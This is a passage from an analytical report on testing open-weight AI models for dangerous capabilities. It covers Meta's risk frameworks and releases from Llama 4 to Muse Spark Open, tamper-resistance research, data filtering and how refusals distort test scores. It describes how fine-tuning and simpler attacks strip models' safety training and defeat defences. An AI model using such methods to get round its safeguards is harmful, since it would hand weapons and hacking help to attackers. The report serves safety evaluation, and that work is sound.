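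OpenAI's fuller test requires a lot of computing and specialists who can assemble suitable training material. Wallace and colleagues do not say what they spent, but they imagine an attacker with a budget of several million dollars. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Such an attacker could therefore buy about as much computing as the original training run used. Few people who download a model have that much money, though a government might.

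Even a test on this scale does not establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data was fairly small, their software for running the model was simple, and they did not try putting back the biology texts they had filtered out at the start. Somebody may also find a better training method after the weights are public.

Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. OpenAI removed the model's refusals, but its reported results cover only the model's own performance, not how well people do with and without it. Meta's 2024 weapons study made that comparison, but may have used a model that still refused. Testing people with a model whose refusals had been removed would be more informative than either study.

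Wallace and colleagues also warn about relying on comparisons with existing models. If each new open-weight release is only slightly more capable than the last, each can look acceptable, but the increases can still add up to a dangerous level of risk. They recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

A test of the released version would be more informative if removing its refusals took months of work instead of minutes. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how well a model's safeguards survive deliberate changes to its weights.

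Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build it into Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, rehearses the attack during training. The program fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, checks how much dangerous material the attack has recovered, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, training tries to make this quantity small:

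a × (danger remaining after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, the program could succeed by making the model useless, because a model with no knowledge is very hard to misuse.

The researchers first used TAR to suppress hazardous knowledge, which they measured with WMDP. They then attacked the model in up to 26 ways. A typical attack made 500 updates to the weights. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, leaving out subjects related to the knowledge they were suppressing.

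| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, the biology score stayed at about half its undefended level. With the earlier defences that the researchers tested, it had risen back above 60%. The new defence also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, a loss that few developers would accept in a product.

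An average over many attacks can also hide the ones that work, and an attacker needs only one. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR held up unevenly against methods that train a small number of added weights, including low-rank adapters, which Lermen and colleagues had used on Llama 2.

TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 8B complied with an average of 72.5% of harmful requests and the TAR version with 63.9%, a difference that hardly matters to someone who wants a model to write scam emails. TAR also lowered the model's score for ordinary conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

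### How long the resistance lasts

Later tests were less favourable to the method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) chose not to compare against TAR, partly because it was delicate and took a lot of computing power to run. They also cite two studies, one of them by Qi and several co-authors of the 2023 paper on Llama 2, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Dombrowski and colleagues, citing the study by Qi and colleagues, say that small differences in an attacker's settings can defeat such defences.

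In a March 2026 journal paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred updates. That is an improvement on the five updates Qi and colleagues needed for a large effect on Llama 2, but running several hundred still takes little work.

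An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simpler, well-known methods on models with defences against fine-tuning, and the attack success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to block access to knowledge that Llama already had. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested leaving most of that knowledge out of training. They trained several non-Llama models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology.

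Their filter first looked for words from a list they had made with the help of Llama 3.3 70B. More than 90% of documents passed this check. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model on the filtered text. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. This cut about 8% of the main training text, and much of what it removed was harmless.

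The filtered models did poorly on dangerous biology and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 training updates on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as the other defences compared. This is probably because removing refusals exposes information already in a model, while an attacker facing a filtered model has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

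The filtered model can still use the missing information if the user supplies it in the prompt, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found that another defence helped against this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

The result also may not carry over fully to bigger models. The researchers trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, below the 57% Dombrowski and colleagues measured for Llama 3.2 1B. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B might learn the subject from fragments a filter missed. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

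OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved how much it used from several biology data sets. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, they found no clear difference in biological ability. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering may explain the different results, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure.

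According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best when a developer removes a whole technical field, and it works poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering might keep knowledge of virology out of a future Llama model, but it would not stop the model from writing hate speech or a scam email.

### The case for tampering tests

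Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. Even 10,000 fine-tuning updates may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unknown whether attackers would find it hard to get the right training data.

This is why they want developers to test models under tampering, which means changing a model in the ways an attacker might and then measuring it. Tests of the released version miss what the model can do once its weights are altered. Such tests also reward the wrong kind of safety work, because a developer can get a good result by adding a shallow refusal.

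Casper and O'Brien also led the filtering study, and other co-authors work on tamper resistance, so they have an interest in seeing this field grow. But their factual claim is easy to check. As of March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release.

They also concede that nobody has settled what a good tampering test should include. Most research covers fine-tuning, but people can also merge models, store the weights less precisely or delete some of them, and each of these changes can weaken safeguards. No existing set of tests covers all these methods, and trying every variation would cost too much.

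## 2025 and 2026: Meta's assessments from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Since February 2025, Meta has published two sets of rules for deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. In that time it has also released the weights of Llama 4, Code World Model, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. In its report on Code World Model, Meta said it had not tested a maliciously fine-tuned version. In April 2026 it promised to train its most capable models in dangerous skills, as a test, before releasing their weights. That promise appears to cover Muse Spark Open, which Meta released six months later.

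### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set out how the company would handle models that might help someone cause a catastrophe through hacking, large-scale fraud, or chemical or biological weapons. Meta wrote attack scenarios for each danger and planned to test how much a model would help with them. It could release a model rated "moderate", meaning one that gives no significant help. If a model gives significant help, it is rated "high", and Meta would keep it in-house unless it could reduce the risk to moderate. A model is "critical" if the attack would not happen without that particular model, and Meta would stop developing it until it found adequate safeguards.

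Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly, partly because outsiders could then assess them too. It wrote much less about what outsiders might do to a model after release. The version it tested was supposed to account for the tools and software that an attacker could add, but the main text does not mention an attacker training the model further. Meta did promise to check that risks would stay within its limits under the planned kind of release, and it could interpret that check as covering retraining.

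The framework's examples of safeguards were fine-tuning, misuse filters, blocking users by country, and releasing a model in stages. People who have the weights can undo the fine-tuning and ignore the filters and country blocks. Unless Meta took into account that outsiders could retrain a released model, it could have fine-tuned a "high" risk model to refuse dangerous requests, lowered its rating to "moderate" and published the weights.

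### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after the framework. The model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, contains no results from tests for dangerous capabilities and does not say what Meta's tests indicated about chemical or biological weapons. For Llama 3.1, Meta had at least described its experiments, so readers could ask whether refusals had affected them.

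Meta did publish some scores for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in that release, as a comparison in its assessment of another model.

### Code World Model and the three models Meta compared it with

Code World Model (CWM) is an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, built for writing code and reasoning about it. On 24 September 2025, Song, Ney and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem. The wording and figures that follow come from the version of the report dated 11 May 2026 (Meta, 2026).

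Meta did not try to show that the model was harmless. It argued that people could already download models that were at least as capable in the dangerous fields. For comparison it chose Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and ran the same tests on all four:

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security questions (WMDP) | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
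| Hacking challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully taken over, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed programs exploited, out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Biology questions (WMDP) | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |

Code World Model never scored higher than all three of the other models on any test. It did beat one or two of them on some tests, for example by solving more hacking challenges than Maverick, so Meta's summary that it was "at or below" other models is true only if it is compared with the best model on each test. Some of the differences are also within the margin of error, which for Code World Model was about 6 percentage points either way on the virology questions.

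On this basis, Meta rated the model "moderate" under its 2025 framework. *CWM* (2025), the model's technical paper, gives the same comparison and rating, so Meta had settled both by October 2025.

The comparison works only if the existing models are an acceptable standard, and in biology they were already strong. Human experts scored 22.0% on the virology questions, slightly below Code World Model, far below gpt-oss, and also below Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick was part of the baseline, so Meta was partly judging its new release against an earlier one whose model card had no such results. Judging each release against the last can also let risk build up gradually, as Wallace and colleagues had warned a month earlier.

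### Why Meta left out malicious fine-tuning

Meta said it did not test a retrained version because it assumed that "a potential malicious user is not an expert in large language model development" and so would not remove the safety training or make the model better at something harmful.

That assumption overlooks that the person who misuses a model need not be the person who altered it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may know nothing about training models, but can download a copy that an expert has altered. Hugging Face already listed thousands of apparently uncensored models when Meta published its assessment.

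Meta cited Volkov's paper on removing Llama 3's refusals in minutes and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, which OpenAI had tested with malicious fine-tuning before release. Both are hard to reconcile with Meta's own assumption. In the May 2026 version, Meta calls fine-tuning "a valuable direction" and says it intends to explore the approach in future evaluations of open models.

Code World Model was also easier to retrain than some of the models in the comparison. At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 64 gigabytes, compared with 960 for Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion weights. An attacker with one rented graphics processor might be able to retrain the smaller model to perform better at a harmful task, but not the larger one. A ranking of the four models as released does not reflect this difference.

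### Whether refusals affected the results

Meta's reason for not removing the refusals was poor, but removing them might have changed few of its results. Many of the tests ask about harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so they are unlikely to trigger refusals. Meta published refusal rates for 13 sets of questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Code World Model refused 0.12% of the computer security questions and none of the others, so removing its refusals could hardly have raised its scores on these tests.

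Only gpt-oss refused more than a trace of the questions. It declined 3.75% of the single-answer questions and 3.29% of the multiple-answer questions in Meta's BioKnowledge test, which covers practical laboratory skills relevant to biological weapons. Meta writes that gpt-oss also refused 3% to 4% of the questions in a second test, about laboratory protocols, but its table shows no refusals there. The refusals may have lowered gpt-oss's scores slightly, but correcting for them would leave Code World Model even further behind, which would strengthen Meta's argument.

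The hacking tests are harder to interpret because in some of them, a model described in general terms how to solve a challenge without carrying out the steps or using its tools. Meta thought safety training might cause this. It called several such answers from gpt-oss possible "soft refusals" and suggested that they might help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hardest challenges. Wallace and colleagues had reported that gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests. The two accounts may differ only because Wallace and colleagues did not count vague advice as a refusal.

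Meta's remark about these answers is not limited to gpt-oss, so Code World Model may have given some too. If so, its 10 solved challenges out of 40 would understate what a version without its safety training could do. Meta acknowledged this in the same passage, writing that a fuller evaluation of offensive skills would include malicious fine-tuning and that it planned to publish such results in future reports.

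Meta did try other ways to improve the model's performance. It allowed very long answers, tried six sets of instructions on some of the biology tests, and counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded once in ten attempts. But it gave the models only basic tools, which it listed as a limitation, and each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes.

None of this shows what training in a harmful skill would have added. OpenAI had gained little from such training with gpt-oss, but Code World Model is a coding model that did comparatively poorly in biology, so it might gain more from biological training.

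### The new framework of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the earlier one. It changed both the definitions of the three levels and what Meta would do at each:

| Level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The attack would not happen without the model: stop development | The model could contribute substantially to an attack while still in development, or an attack would not happen without it and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release: continue only with safeguards |
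| High | The model gives significant help with an attack: do not release | Deployment could contribute substantially to an attack: deploy with safeguards |
| Moderate | No significant help: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The new wording for "high" sounds more permissive, since "do not release" has become "deploy with mitigations". In practice the difference may be small, because the 2025 framework also allowed Meta to reduce a high-risk model's rating to moderate. Both versions therefore depend on what Meta accepts as an adequate safeguard.

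The more important change for open weights is in the testing. Meta now says it typically assesses risk using a version of the model from before it added safeguards. This is the right starting point for weights that anyone can alter, because if a model is not dangerous before its safety training, removing that training should not make it dangerous.

Meta then tests the safeguards against attackers whose abilities depend on how the model is released. For a hosted model, it considers people who send clever prompts. For open weights, or a hosted model that customers may fine-tune, it also considers "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". The 2025 framework had no equivalent sentence.

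Meta also commits to training the model in dangerous skills if it is considering releasing the weights. It writes that it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most that the model could do. The section on hacking likewise requires tests of fine-tuned versions before an open-weight release. Meta also writes that its testing "may" include a helpful-only version. Together these cover both things Gade and colleagues had asked for in 2023, but Meta firmly promises only the capability training. A team could in principle train a model to be better at biology and still leave some of its refusals in place.

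The framework also weakens the argument that Meta had used for Code World Model. In 2025 Meta counted a catastrophe as new only if people could not cause it with existing tools and resources. In 2026 it changed this to existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta therefore no longer assumes that an attacker already has other companies' chatbots, at least when it decides which catastrophes to guard against. It can now rate a model high because the model is a material factor in an attack, even if a different model could have given the same help. Meta still tests comparable models and reports their scores as context.

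### What would count as a safeguard on open weights

The framework's most specific example of a biological safeguard is a test called BioTIER, which measures how a model responds to requests that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta would want at least 80% of responses to be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% under each attack in "a typical adversarial attack portfolio".

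These minimum figures are understandable for a hosted service, though 40% still leaves a persistent attacker many useful answers. For open weights, the value of the test depends on whether the portfolio includes fine-tuning. A model that relies on ordinary refusal training would almost certainly fail if Meta included an attack like the one Lermen and colleagues used on Llama 2. Without such an attack, a pass shows how the model responds to prompts but not how a retrained copy would behave.

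Together with the sentence about attackers who can retrain a model, the rule should mean that Meta does not release the weights of a high-risk model without evidence that its safeguards survive retraining. The tamper-resistance research of 2024 to 2026 produced few safeguards that come close to meeting that standard, and none that Meta could simply add to a finished model of this size.

The framework covers only what Meta calls "Frontier AI". A model qualifies if Meta used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. It also qualifies if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models, or if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able, without safeguards, to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for every release of such a model, open or closed.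 It also promises to update a report promptly when circumstances change its earlier assessment, such as a model's move from closed deployment to open release.

### Muse Spark stays closed in April

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 but, unlike with its Llama models, did not release the weights. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reported that Meta hoped to open-source future versions. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta’s Biggest AI Bet Yet* says Meta had assessed the model's safeguards under the new framework and planned a safety report.

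A summary of that report, PulseAugur's *Meta releases Muse Spark LLM after safety and risk assessment*, says Meta's initial assessment found high chemical and biological risk. Meta then added several layers of safeguards and released the model through Meta AI, its own assistant. The summary is brief and secondhand, but it is consistent with what Meta wrote about a later closed version. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, cites that model's "state-of-the-art refusal" on tests of hazardous chemistry and biology, and continues, "We therefore release Muse Spark Contemplating within Meta AI."

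That reasoning makes sense for a hosted model, but it would not justify publishing the model's weights, because it depends on refusals that anyone who downloaded the weights could remove.

High biological risk would have been a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed, but Meta may have had others. In October, six months after the launch, Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, said that Meta's general policy is not to open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported his comments, citing Bloomberg. Keeping a model closed also lets Meta charge for access, and Claw Times reported that Meta planned to do so with Muse Spark.

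### Muse Glimmer, August 2026

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced. The model has about 30 billion weights, and Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. A compressed copy fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that, unlike Llama's, has no list of forbidden uses.

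Meta's main safety statement is in the model card on *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, its download page for the compressed copies. Meta says there that Muse Glimmer is not "Frontier AI", because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The framework's promises about capability training and preparedness reports therefore did not apply. Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three of the framework's fields: chemical and biological risk, hacking, and loss of control (people becoming unable to direct an AI system or shut it down).

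Meta inferred Muse Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which had received "moderate or lower" in both, because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. The inference is sensible for the models as Meta built them, but Muse Spark 1.0 was a closed model. The framework requires hacking tests of a fine-tuned version only when Meta plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. Unless Meta had fine-tuned Muse Spark 1.0 for those tests anyway, its ratings do not cover what Muse Glimmer could do after someone fine-tuned it.

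Meta did not infer the chemical and biological rating in this way, which would make sense if it had rated Muse Spark high in that field. It tested Muse Glimmer directly. The results for three sets of biology questions can be set beside those in the Code World Model report:

| Test | Human experts | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% | 47.4% | 41.5% | 58.9% |
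| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% | 48.1% | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Virology | 22.0% | 23.8% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 48.0% |

The first three columns of scores come from the earlier report and the last two from the Muse Glimmer card, so differences in the question sets or settings may explain part of the gaps. Even so, Muse Glimmer scored well above both the experts and Code World Model, which is about the same size. Meta released Muse Glimmer eleven months after the Code World Model report.

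Meta could point out that this made little difference to what was available. Google's Gemma 4 31B, also open-weight and about the same size, beat Muse Glimmer on all three tests, and Kimi K3, a much stronger Chinese model, did better still. But the models Meta compares its releases with had improved too, so a new model could score far above the previous one and still look unremarkable by comparison.

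Muse Glimmer's exemption from the framework means that the promised tests apply to the largest models, which are the hardest to retrain. Hobbyists can alter a 30-billion-weight model on rented equipment for little money, but a model of that size falls outside the promise as long as Meta has a more capable one of its own.

### Muse Spark Open, October 2026

DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would also open the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2. On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with further safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل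 والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site SiliconANGLE.

According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said it had added the extra training because people can modify open-weight models and deploy them on their own. Meta had not publicly acknowledged the problem this clearly with Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. Whether the training helps depends on what it consisted of. More examples of refusals would make the released version more cautious, but in the tests by Yang and colleagues, stricter safety training made no visible difference after fine-tuning. Training designed to resist tampering might slow an attacker down, and Meta could measure by how much.

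Mint also reports that the model passed release criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which is not the title of the April document. It may be a later version under a new name, or a mistake in Mint's article. If the criteria match those in the April document, they should have included capability training and a test of the safeguards against someone able to retrain the model.

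Muse Spark Open probably counts as "Frontier AI" under the April definition. It is based on version 1.2, so it is likely to be at least as advanced as the original Muse Spark. If Meta did find that the original was high-risk in biology without its safeguards, one of the criteria covers this case. The framework also gives the change from a closed model to an open one as an example of a reason to update a preparedness report.

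The biological finding makes this release harder to justify than Muse Glimmer's. Meta may have concluded after more testing that the model was not high-risk, removed some of the dangerous knowledge, or decided that the new safety training was strong enough. Scores from a version without safeguards would support the first two explanations, while the third would require results from serious attempts to train the refusals away.

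The model's size offers limited protection. At one byte per weight, it takes up 816 gigabytes, and Mint reports that it can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to a terabyte of memory between them. Retraining the model takes more memory than running it, but Dombrowski and colleagues had altered Llama 3.1 405B on one machine, and a better-funded group could use several.

Published comparisons with other models do not show how much risk the release added. Arab 48 reports that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, below Kimi K3's 85, but scored higher than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools. These figures come from Meta's own table and do not measure help with weapons or hacking, whether the model's refusals are intact or removed.

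No evaluation report on Muse Spark Open had turned up by late October 2026.

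## What each kind of test can show about weights that anyone can change

In its assessments of Llama 3.1 and Code World Model, Meta argued from test results to a conclusion about releasing the weights. It never set the argument out step by step, but it needs something like this:

1. The tested model gave little help with dangerous tasks.
2. The tests would have picked up substantial help if that model had given any.
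3. People who have the weights cannot easily make a version that helps much more than the tested one.
4. Therefore, releasing the weights adds little risk.

If people can cheaply remove a model's refusals, step 3 is in doubt. The developer of a hosted model can defend that step by controlling which version people use, but Meta can't do this once it has published the weights. The conclusion may still be true, because a model without refusals may lack dangerous knowledge. But Meta has to support step 3 with evidence, either by testing altered versions or by showing that refusals made little difference to the results.

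In symbols, let h(m) be the help that version m of a model can give an attacker. Let V be all the versions that people could afford to make from the weights, including the released one, m₀. The risk depends on the most helpful of them:

highest h(m) in V ≥ h(m₀)

A test of the released model gives only a minimum for how much harm people could do with its weights, since they can also change them, but showing that the release is safe requires a maximum.

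The US government had already adopted this way of thinking. An executive order of October 2023 defined a large general-purpose model as a possible threat to public safety if it performs well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using those abilities. The definition appears in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

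### Refusal rates

A refusal rate describes the unmodified model. It is useful to a company that wants to put Llama in a customer-service chatbot, where people can type prompts but cannot change the weights. It is almost no use for judging a copy that someone has altered, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that a high refusal rate does not make the refusals harder to remove.

Refusal rates are more informative when testers report them next to capability scores, because they show how far refusals could have lowered those scores. Although refusing half the questions makes a model look cautious in a safety evaluation, in a capability test it means that testers don't learn whether the model could have answered them.

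### How many points refusals can hide

Suppose a model takes an exam on a dangerous subject, and the testers count every refusal as a wrong answer. Call the share of correct answers c and the share of refusals r. Somebody then removes the refusals, and the model's answers to the other questions stay the same. Its new score is:

new score = c + a × r

Here a is the model's accuracy on the questions it used to refuse. Nobody knows a in advance, but it must lie between 0 and 1, so the new score must lie between c and c + r. Two invented models show why the size of r matters:

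| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 30% |
| Refused | 4% | 50% |
| Answered wrongly | 36% | 20% |
| Highest possible score without refusals | 64% | 80% |
| Score if equally accurate on the refused questions | 62.5% | 60% |

Refusals lower model A's score by at most 4 points, so its 60% is close to its real ability. They could lower model B's score by as many as 50 points. The two scores differ by 30 points, but if each model would be as accurate on the questions it refused as on those it answered, the real difference is only 2.5 points. That estimate is a guess, because a model may refuse the most hazardous questions, and those may also be the hardest. The 4- and 50-point limits don't depend on this assumption.

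By this calculation, removing Code World Model's refusals could have added only about a tenth of a point in one subject, so most of Meta's question-and-answer results for the model remain sound. By contrast, the released gpt-oss refused on OpenAI's long-answer biology test and scored zero. The upper limit on its score without refusals would have been close to 100%, which is too high to be informative.

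The limit assumes that removing refusals adds no knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found good support for this in Llama 3, whose scores on hazardous multiple-choice questions changed by a point or less when they removed its refusals. The limit also assumes that the testers identified every refusal. A model that gives a vague answer instead of a useful one has in effect refused, and Meta suspected that this had happened in its hacking tests. If testers score such an answer as an ordinary mistake, both r and the limit will be too low.

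Long tasks raise the figure in a different way. If a hacking task has ten steps and the model has a 4% chance of refusing at each, it will complete all ten without refusing only about 66% of the time (0.96^10). The r in the formula should then be 34%, the share of tasks with at least one refusal, though some of those tasks would succeed anyway if the model could try again. Meta's autonomous hacking test of Llama 3.1 allowed up to 100 rounds of commands, and without a count of refusals, nobody outside the company can calculate a limit for it.

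Training a model on harmful material can raise its score further than stripping can. Stripping affects only the questions the model refused, which for model A are 4% of the exam. Training can also teach it the answers to the 36% it got wrong, so the only limit is a perfect score. How far an attacker would get depends on the data and money available. gpt-oss improved little when OpenAI trained it in hacking, but that is one result with one model.

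A note in the *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report gives an example of people adding knowledge to a model after its release. Evo is an open model that works with DNA instead of ordinary text. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that, less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre argued that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public, though it didn't suggest that anyone had retrained Evo to cause harm.

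### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares people who have a model with people who don't, and refusals can shrink the difference it measures.

A smaller difference is also harder to detect. For a study that compares the average scores of two equal groups, a textbook formula gives the number of teams needed in each:

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely scores vary. The 2.8 comes from two conventions: a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose a model without refusals would raise scores by one standard deviation, enough to lift an average team above about 84% of the teams working without it. The study would need 16 teams in each group, or 63 if refusals cut the benefit in half. With only 16 per group, it would miss that smaller benefit about seven times in ten, and the researchers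 would correctly report that they had found no significant uplift.

Meta did not publish how many teams took part in its chemical and biological weapons study or how many times the model refused. The result therefore does not show whether the model was unable to help or could have helped a good deal if it had not refused.

Other studies reached similar findings. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) cite two that found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. In July 2024 NTIA went further than these findings, writing that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift over what was already online. But in the same chapter it said it was unclear how open models compared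 with closed models and search engines as sources of such information.

A positive result would be much easier to interpret than a null one. If people do significantly better with a model that still refuses some of their questions, a version that doesn't refuse should help them at least as much. An uplift study of a released chat model can therefore give evidence that the weights pose a risk, but a null result cannot rule that risk out.

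### Comparisons with models that people already have

For Code World Model, Meta argued instead that people could already download models that were at least as capable. This argument can hold even after someone removes the model's refusals, because people can remove them from the other open models too. The relevant comparison is therefore between the models with refusals removed from all of them. Refusals distort that comparison, making Code World Model look relatively less capable when it refuses and relatively more capable when the other models do.

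Say the tested model scores 50%, the comparison model scores 55%, and the developer concludes that the new model is no more capable than the old one. Applying the same limits as before gives:

| Which model refuses 20% of questions | Tested model, stripped | Comparison model, stripped | Does the conclusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested model | 50% to 70% | 55% | It may not |
| Only the comparison model | 50% | 55% to 75% | Yes |
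| Both | 50% to 70% | 55% to 75% | It may not |

A test understates a model's risk when that model refuses to answer. If the older model used for comparison refuses instead, the finding is cautious, because the older model is more capable than it appears. This happened with Meta's question sets for Code World Model, where nearly all the refusals came from gpt-oss, the comparison model.

This reasoning changes when the comparison model is hosted. People can't download a hosted model's weights and remove its safety training, so its refusals limit what they can get from it, except where clever prompts or a fine-tuning service get around them. The fair comparison is between an open model stripped of its safety training and a hosted model in the form the public can use. Meta's phishing test did this by comparing helpful-only Llama models with the public version of GPT-4 Turbo.

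Even a sound comparison with other systems does not show that the level of risk is acceptable. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### The argument from base weights

Meta published base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which had no refusal training to remove. Anyone who wanted a model without refusals could start from those, as Hartford did with an earlier Llama. Meta's defenders can therefore argue that removing the refusals from the chat model gives attackers little that they didn't already have, however quickly researchers can do it.

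Although this is a good reply to the claim that stripping creates a new danger, it doesn't make a good case for testing the chat model, because it relies on the fact that a version without refusals was available from the first day. A developer who accepts the argument should test a base model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Meta had such models when it tested Llama 3.1. The raw base model is unsuitable because it may continue a question instead of answering it, and so score below its actual ability.

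The two routes are also not quite equal. Llama 2-Chat with its safety training removed keeps what it gained from more than a million human comparisons of answers, while a volunteer who starts from the base weights has to find a substitute for those comparisons. And the argument applies only to models whose base weights are public.

### Marginal risk

The most serious defence is that a risk assessment should measure how much risk a model adds. Phishing, malware and hate speech all existed before Llama, so showing that a model can produce them is not enough reason to withhold it. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers that included Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, built their paper around this idea. They define marginal risk as the amount by which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search.

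Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to work through six things:

- what the threat is, who would carry it out and with what resources
- how much of that risk exists without open models
- what defences exist already
- what evidence there is that open models add to the risk
- how easily society could defend against the addition
- which assumptions and uncertainties the answer depends on

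They applied this to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also tried the method themselves on two threats. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They expected such judgments to change as models improved. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. They write that an image model trained for this purpose, once published, is much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop.

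That second case also counts against Meta's later reason for leaving out malicious fine-tuning, which was that a typical attacker is not an expert in training models.

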